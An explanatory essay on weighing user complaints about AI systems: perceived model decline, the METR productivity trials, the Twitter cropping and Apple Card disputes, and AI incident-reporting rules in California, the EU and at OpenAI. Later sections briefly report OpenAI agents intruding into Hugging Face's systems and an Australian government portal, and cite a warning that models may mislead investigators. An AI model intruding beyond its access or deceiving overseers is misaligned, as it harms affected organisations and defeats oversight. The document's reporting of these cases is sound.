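People who use a chatbot for real work find faults that tests miss, but they are easily mistaken about whether the chatbot has changed. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (August 2025), the programmer Simon Willison passed on the news that a botched software update had made one of Anthropic's models worse for 56.5 hours. He found this notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. If he is right, people often complain even when a model hasn't got worse, so a single complaint is weak evidence that it has.

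### How an unchanged model can seem worse

Chance alone can produce an honest complaint. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests, independently of one another, and a programmer makes 30 requests a day. She will usually see about three failures, but on roughly one day in 39 she will see at least seven. If a million people use the model this way, about 26,000 of them will see that many on any given day. Similarly, someone who subscribes because the first week went unusually well will probably find the second week worse, even if the model has not changed.

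Users also attempt harder tasks as they learn what a model can do. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 20% to 60% of a user's work, the failure rate she sees rises from 18% to 34%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A model's novelty also wears off. In July 2023, many people were saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had declined. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing more of its flaws. This fits the study of over a million votes in which people judged unchanged models more harshly over time.

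Complaints also prompt more complaints. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) report in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that an alleged leak of GPT-4's design in the summer of 2023 came with a widely read claim that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money. A user who has read such a claim will look for faults, and she will find some because every model makes mistakes.

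### Believing they were faster

Even experts can misjudge how well an AI system is working for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and they supplied 246 real tasks averaging about two hours each. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

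The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but a 20% saving is well outside that range. Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate than the developers', with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

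Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have wrongly assumed that they were also working faster.

The trial is less damaging to first-hand reports than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the 19% slowdown from the times developers themselves recorded for each task. Other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown, so the developers seem to have reported individual tasks accurately enough. They went wrong when they compared many tasks with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed because no developer did the same task both ways.

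So the trial is a good reason to doubt a user who says that AI makes her a fifth faster. It is also some reason to doubt one who says that Claude is worse than last month, since she too is comparing averages from memory. But it is hardly any reason to doubt a user who says that an AI agent deleted her file. She only has to notice that the file is gone, without averaging anything or imagining what would have happened otherwise. She could still be wrong about what deleted it, which might have been her own clean-up script, but the computer's logs may show what did.

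The slowdown itself soon became out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Those who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
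| New recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the new data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

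The second trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than they were a year earlier. A developer who now says AI speeds her up may well be right, and the 2025 result is a poor reason to correct her.

It remains a reason to doubt her figure. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, but that is not very reassuring, since the 24% and 20% that developers gave in 2025 were also consistent. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

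### When a changed model is not a weaker one

An outside test soon seemed to support the people who complained about GPT-4 in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had released in March and June. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took the study as proof of their impressions, but Zou said it was very hard to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

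Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a change in a model's behaviour does not show that it has lost a capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Companies then adjust its behaviour with cheaper training, which they repeat often. After this later training, the model may still be able to do a task but no longer do it when a user asks in the usual way.

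The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on a list of primes, 50% on an even mix and 100% on a list of composites, so its score depends entirely on the share of composites in the test.

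The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4 still did much worse in June. But Chen and colleagues chose their composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any with a factor below 30. About 67% of composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that used only the last digit to call these numbers composite, and called all others prime, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't prove GPT-4 worked that way, but it makes the 84% weak evidence of a mathematical skill that GPT-4 later lost.

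Users had still lost something. In June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also began to put extra text around computer code, which could break a program that ran its answers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in slides from that October, said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability, so someone who had spent weeks working out the old prompts would have to revise them. A user could therefore be right that GPT-4 no longer did what she needed, but the evidence did not show that it had become stupider.

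Comparing two versions three months apart also gives little idea of when a change began. For *ChatLog* (2023), researchers instead put the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common tests were below 5%, which suggests that their own large drops were not typical.

### Cropped photos and credit limits

Two earlier disputes over deployed algorithms began with public complaints on Twitter and ended differently. The first was about Twitter's own software, which cropped photos around the point where it predicted people would look first. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it kept a white face and cut out a black one. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had run 200 trials for each pair of groups before launch and found no racial or gender bias.

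One example proves almost nothing about bias, as a user pointed out at the time. If two faces don't both fit in the crop, the software has to drop one, and fair software would keep the white face half the time. If biased software kept it 54% of the time, that result would be only 1.08 times as likely with biased software as with fair software. Another user therefore ran 92 trials with a standard set of photographs and found that the software favoured black faces.

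Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, using photos of celebrities. They worked for Twitter, so this was a developer evaluation, but its results were unfavourable to the company. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the software chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over black people 54% of the time. It chose white women over black women 57% of the time, and white men over black men 52% of the time.

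The complaints about race were right about the direction of the bias, but it was far smaller than the viral examples suggested. Twitter's first test was too small to detect it reliably. If the true rate was already 54%, a test of 200 trials would give a result at least two standard errors from an even split only about 19% of the time. The user's 92 trials may have shown the opposite pattern because they used a white background, against which darker faces stand out. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds.

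Users had also complained that Twitter's software cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that at most three crops in 100 missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, tested photos like those users had posted, of women at full length on red carpets in front of walls of logos. Twitter's software cropped 138 of these 336 photos, or 41%, in the way users had described. Google's and Apple's hardly ever did. Twitter's software had usually picked out a logo or an accessory, so users were right about what it did but probably wrong if they thought it was responding to women's bodies.

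Twitter stopped cropping standard photos automatically and let users see how their pictures would look before posting. Its researchers argued that people should control how they appear, even if the software treats every group equally.

The other dispute began in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur complained that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination. A co-founder of Apple then said he too had received much better terms than his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, raised both women's limits within days.

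The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The regulator's staff analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision about everyone who had complained to the regulator. Couples who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

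Unequal limits are common even without discrimination, so they are weak evidence of it. The couples couldn't easily have known this, because customer service couldn't explain the difference to the entrepreneur, and the regulator criticised the companies for their lack of transparency. Husbands with lower limits than their wives also had less reason to join a public argument about bias against women.

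The regulator's clean result is limited because comparing women and men with equivalent credit histories can't show whether women have weaker histories due to past discrimination. The regulator also called unequal access to credit a systemic problem. Its investigation didn't clear the card of other faults, either. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, later ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million over wrongful charges and mishandled disputes, an action Chopra announced in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*.

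Here is how the complaints fared, claim by claim. Nobody had good reason to doubt the experiences.

| | Experience | Event | Cause | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 got worse | Its answers seemed worse | Its behaviour did change | Probably later training, with no evidence of lost capability | Unknown for most uses |
| Twitter favoured white faces | The crops looked racist | It did crop out black faces | Unsettled, though contrast may matter | 54% of choices, against 50% if fair |
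| Twitter cropped to women's bodies | The crops looked sexist | It did make such crops | Usually logos or accessories | 41% of red-carpet photos, but at most 3% of a broader sample |
| Apple Card gave women less credit | The limits seemed unfair | Some wives did get far lower limits | Differing credit histories, according to the regulator | No pattern among comparable applicants |

### What makes a user's report stronger

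The people who complained were right about what happened, but they were mostly wrong or guessing about the causes. A user who thinks an AI system has got worse can make her report much more useful by ruling out the usual mistakes.

A user who reports a failure should save the transcript so that other people can judge the answers without relying on her memory. It should include the whole conversation and any standing instructions, since a screenshot of one absurd answer may leave out the request that produced it. Chen and colleagues published all their questions and GPT-4's answers, which made it easy for critics to find the problem with the prime numbers. But a transcript of one bad answer doesn't establish a decline, because a model that has always failed 10% of the time will still produce many bad answers.

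A report of decline is stronger if it names the exact version of the model and compares it with an earlier one. If a user asks both versions the same question on the same day and the older one does just as badly, her tasks or standards have probably changed. If the older one does better, the decline is more likely to be in the model itself. This comparison isn't always possible, since in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. The version of the app matters too, because the faults in Claude Code lay outside the model.

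Repeating a request under the same settings shows whether a failure was bad luck. Suppose a user knows from experience that a model passes a certain task 90% of the time, and she suspects the rate has fallen to 50%. One failure is 5 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. If she runs the task five more times and the model fails four times, that result is about 350 times as likely at the lower rate. She should leave out the original failure, since it was her reason for choosing that task. She also has to keep the instructions and the amount of reasoning the same, because a change in either could explain the result, as the white background may have done in the user's test of Twitter's software.

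A blinded comparison removes the effects of novelty and rumour. A friend or a short program can shuffle pairs of answers from the old and new versions and hide which is which. If the user picks the new version's answer as worse in at least nine of ten pairs, a result that guessing would produce only about 1% of the time, this shows she can tell the versions apart and likes the new one less. The new version may still be no less accurate, because people can prefer a flattering answer without knowing where it came from.

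Dates are useful evidence when they match a change that the user didn't know about. The fault that Willison described lasted from 17:30 on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August 2025 (UTC). Suppose a user complained, before Anthropic announced the fault, that Claude had suddenly got worse at a particular moment in that period. A mistaken user who named a random moment in a 30-day month would hit that period about 8% of the time. If users affected by the fault always named a moment within it, the match would multiply the odds that the complaint was sound by about 13. The match would add nothing if the user had already read the announcement, and very little if the company changed something every other day, since almost any date would then match. Users also can't match a date to a change that the company never publishes, and in 2023 Willison said that the lack of release notes might be the biggest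 story of all.

Finally, the user should say whether she had read other people's complaints before she noticed the fault, because independent reports are much stronger evidence than copied ones. When three different bugs affected Claude in August 2025, users described different symptoms, which suggests they weren't simply copying one another.

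## When a report is reason enough to investigate

Most people who complain about an AI system take none of these precautions. Suppose an accounts clerk sends the developer two sentences saying that the AI agent her firm uses to pay bills has paid a supplier twice. She hasn't saved the transcript, she doesn't know which version she was using, and she may have approved the payment twice herself. Her report may still give the developer a very good reason to investigate, even though the developer doesn't yet have good reason to believe the agent is faulty.

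Before the developer announces a fault, it should be fairly sure that there is one. An inquiry only has to be worth more than it costs. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault given the report, $d$ the sensitivity of the inquiry, $H$ the harm that finding the fault would avert, and $C$ the cost of the inquiry. Then the inquiry is worth making if:

$$C < p \times d \times H$$

Say the clerk's report makes a fault 5% likely. An inquiry would find a real fault half the time, and finding it would save customers 2 million dollars in duplicate payments:

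$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

The developer should therefore be willing to spend up to 50,000 dollars on the inquiry, even though it thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent works. With the same stakes and sensitivity, checking the payment records for 1,000 dollars is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is just 0.1%, while a 400,000-dollar audit needs a probability of 40%. These figures don't change how sure the developer should be before it tells customers that the agent is broken.

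If the inquiry finds nothing, the probability falls only from 5% to about 2.6%, so the developer should tell the clerk that it looked and could easily have missed something.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the developer gets 1,000 reports like this in a year, each about a different possible fault. If it spends 50,000 dollars investigating each one, it will spend 50 million dollars in total, find 25 of the 50 real faults and avert 50 million dollars of harm. The other 975 investigations will find nothing. A manager who judged the investigators by how often they found a fault would close the department, even though the harm it averts equals its cost.

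The developer can do much better by checking the logs first. Suppose this check costs 1,000 dollars per report and lets through 80% of the real faults but only 10% of the baseless reports. Of the 1,000 reports, 40 real ones and 95 baseless ones then get a full inquiry. The total cost falls to 7.75 million dollars, and the developer still finds 20 faults and averts 40 million dollars of harm. Because a cheap check removes most of the cost of false alarms, that cost is seldom a good reason to ignore a report altogether.

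False alarms can do other harm, though. An inquiry can "find" a fault that isn't there. If that happens with 2% of sound products, and withdrawing a sound product costs 500,000 dollars, the expected loss is 9,500 dollars for each report, so the most the developer should spend on the inquiry drops from 50,000 dollars to 40,500. Too many alarms also teach people to ignore them, as the Therac-25's operators learned to ignore its harmless stoppages. And if the inquiry is into a person, as it was with the sub-postmasters, the harm it would do to her if she is innocent also counts against it.

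A developer that doesn't have time to investigate every report should start with the inquiries that avert the most expected harm per dollar spent, which may not be the ones about the worst failures. If the clerk's inquiry would cost $25,000, it would avert an expected $2 of harm per dollar. Another report might have a 30% chance of being right about a smaller fault, with $100,000 at stake. If a $5,000 inquiry would have a 90% chance of finding that fault if it exists, it would avert an expected $5.40 of harm per dollar and should come first.

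The formula is also easy to abuse, because anyone can allege a larger harm without having more evidence. A claim that the agent is about to lose $2 billion, for example, would seem to justify a $50 million inquiry. The developer should therefore estimate the harm itself, and should usually consider a report less probable the greater the alleged harm.

### Rudner on how much evidence is enough

Costs clearly matter to the decision to investigate. Philosophers disagree about whether they also matter to what a scientist should accept as true. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they do in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

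1. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
2. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense of serious.
4. So scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

In Rudner's example, people would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

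Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, thinks that inductive risk enters long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In one study she discusses, pathologists looked for liver tumours in rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts disagreed about which borderline slides showed tumours. Counting more of these slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm about dioxin, while counting fewer raises the risk of missing real harm. The developer of the payment agent faces a similar choice when it decides what to search its logs for. If it counts only identical payments as duplicates, it will miss a second payment that differs by a bank fee.

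Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. Their job, he argued, is to say how probable a hypothesis is, and other people can decide what to do. He imagined a vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a monkey. The doctor should demand more evidence of safety than the vet, so a single decision to accept that the vaccine is safe can't suit both, but both can use the same probability. Isaac Levi drew a related distinction between deciding what to do and deciding what to believe, and held that only the first requires value judgments of Rudner's kind.

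Rudner had foreseen an objection like Jeffrey's. He replied that a scientist who says a hypothesis is 5% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that the evidence supports the first to that degree. This isn't very convincing, because a person can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a statement about her own confidence. But she does have to communicate her confidence. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering how they have to report their results. If a report form has boxes only for "fault found" and "no fault found", an inspector who is 30% sure of a fault has to tick one, and which one she should tick depends on what the reader will do next.

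For complaints, Jeffrey and Levi are mostly right. The 2 million dollars at stake doesn't make it more likely that the agent paid twice. If an engineer rounds 5% up to 10% because so much money is involved, and her manager then multiplies 10% by the 2 million dollars, they have counted the stakes twice and will approve an inquiry costing up to 200,000 dollars instead of 100,000. She should report 5% and leave the stakes to the manager. When she has to answer yes or no, she has to make a value judgment, but she can say which mistake she was trying harder to avoid.

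### Collecting complaints about AI

A developer can only make these calculations about reports that reach it in a usable form. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and a large group of colleagues proposed ways to achieve this for general-purpose AI, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They borrowed from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report weaknesses and sometimes pay them for it. The proposal has three parts:

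- People who find a flaw would describe it on a standard form and follow agreed rules about how they test.
- Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might concern, since a flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's.

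A standard form makes an inquiry easier, because the developer doesn't have to write back to ask which version failed. Legal protection should bring in reports from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. The shared system would make it harder for a company to tell each person who complains that nobody else has had the problem. However, the proposal is mainly meant for researchers, and an accounts clerk may give up on a form designed for researchers. Longpre's later FLARE-AI system also invites reports from ordinary users.

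In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026), a response to a new law in New York, Matias and Zhang found that much of this groundwork was still missing. They say no standards exist for AI incidents, and developers can't easily observe what happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the clerk's firm ran such a model on its own computers, the company that trained it would have no logs to check. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone in the supply chain. They think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so they want cheaper reporting and stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

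Public databases collect incidents that have already come to light. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD runs an incident monitor to give policy makers evidence. Both depend heavily on news coverage, so they contain what journalists found interesting. Suppose newspapers report one in ten injuries caused by self-driving cars, but only one in 10,000 cases in which software wrongly refuses someone a benefit. A hundred injuries would then produce ten entries, the same number as 100,000 wrongful refusals.

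An entry in an incident database also doesn't necessarily describe a failure of the technology. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database is based on a press report that a former police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The device may have worked correctly. Databases like these are good for finding out whether a kind of incident has ever happened and for finding other people who have experienced it, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens or which product is safest.

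### California's reporting portal

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" through a website run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law's text, as CounselStack gives it, reports are to include the date, a short and plain description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

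Very few complaints will qualify. According to the National Law Review, the incidents covered by the law include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Duplicate payments don't count, and neither would any of the drops in quality that Claude's users complained about. Members of the public will seldom know that a model deceived its developer, so the channel will probably be most useful to employees and people whose systems an AI has attacked.

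Outsiders can't yet learn much from the reports people submit. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the legislators and governor who receive them may see versions with trade secrets removed. The state will begin publishing its own account of the incidents in 2027. Until then, someone who has reported a failure can't find out whether others have reported it too.

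### What the EU's rules require now

The EU's AI Act requires less evidence for a report when the stakes are higher, much as Rudner would have advised. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident once it finds a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused it, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects the system caused the death, and within ten days. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause.

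The Act also separates investigating from reaching a verdict. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and after a complaint it can use many of its powers even before opening an investigation. It must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules.

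Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed some of the Act but not all of it. In November 2026 the position was as follows:

| Rule | Who it is for | What sets it off | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports on the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of those models | A serious incident | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | A likely causal link, or a suspected one if someone died | Disputed |
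| Complaints to a national authority | Anyone | Grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Complaints about general-purpose models | Companies that build products on them | A reasoned account of the facts and the alleged breach | Yes, since August 2026 |

Sources disagree about whether the reporting duty for high-risk systems has started. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists it as in force from 2 August 2026, while the law firm Pinsent Masons includes incident reporting among the high-risk duties that the amendments postponed. The text supports Digital Policy Alert, because the amendments delay only the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. But this makes little practical difference, because it is hard to show that any provider owes a report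 until the definition applies, in December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission still hadn't published its final guidance on these reports in late July.

Developers of the most powerful models have a much clearer duty. The Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), and the Commission says that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about outside evaluations and how companies monitor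 models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step, so receiving one isn't evidence that a company has done anything wrong.

Anyone may complain, but only about a breach of the Act. A chatbot that hides that it is a chatbot breaches the Act, but one that gives worse answers than last month probably doesn't. The authorities have to take complaints into account, but they don't have to investigate each one. Some people may have had nowhere to send a complaint, because by late July only a few member states had told the Commission which authority to contact.

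### What each side can see

Laws that rely only on developers' reports or only on victims' complaints will miss cases that the other source would have caught. In 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own AI agents. Hugging Face could see signs of the intrusion on its servers, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing. In another case, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal before it told the government, and victims can't report intrusions they don't know about.

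OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules covered it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report it, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason for doubt is that the EU AI Act generally excludes testing done before a model goes on the market.

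In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own procedure for such cases. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a model's unexpected behaviour, and investigators then consider what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026), OpenAI can disclose an incident even if it harmed no one and isn't part of a pattern. That is a sensibly low threshold. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more work within 12.

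However, OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of them. Complex cases often involve other organisations, so the people with the most reason to want a quick answer may wait the longest. The company also decides what to publish. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. The company warns that the published cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

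An independent evaluator can use both kinds of evidence if she has access to the complaints as well as the system. Without the complaints, she has to guess what to test, and ordinary trials will probably miss a rare fault. If several complaints mention that the bank's website had just timed out, she can make it time out on purpose. She can also investigate a random sample of complaints to estimate what share are valid, a figure the developer has a reason to understate. If she works with several developers, she may notice that customers of different developers have described the same fault.

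Without the logs, she doesn't know how many payments the agent made, so she can't work out a failure rate. She also can't tell which version of the model handled the clerk's payment, on which server or under which instructions. If she fails to reproduce the fault, she can't tell whether it never existed or the developer has since fixed it.

The evaluator could settle some of these questions within minutes by checking the logs. Suppose 1% of payments went through a faulty server, and she looks up 30 payments that customers complained about. If the server had nothing to do with the complaints, she would expect to find it in none or perhaps one of the 30. If she finds it in 24, it very probably caused those complaints, and the other six need a different explanation.

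In Europe, evaluators may get such records through the AI Office, which can order companies it supervises to keep data and documents and to give access to their systems. It can also appoint outside experts to help it. But logs contain only what the developer chose to have its system record. Matias and Zhang also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this, so a model's own account of what it did may be false.

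A log also covers only what happened inside the system. It can show whether the clerk clicked "approve" once or twice, and whether the agent sent the bank one instruction or two. To find out whether the supplier received the money twice, the evaluator would have to ask the clerk for her firm's bank statement.
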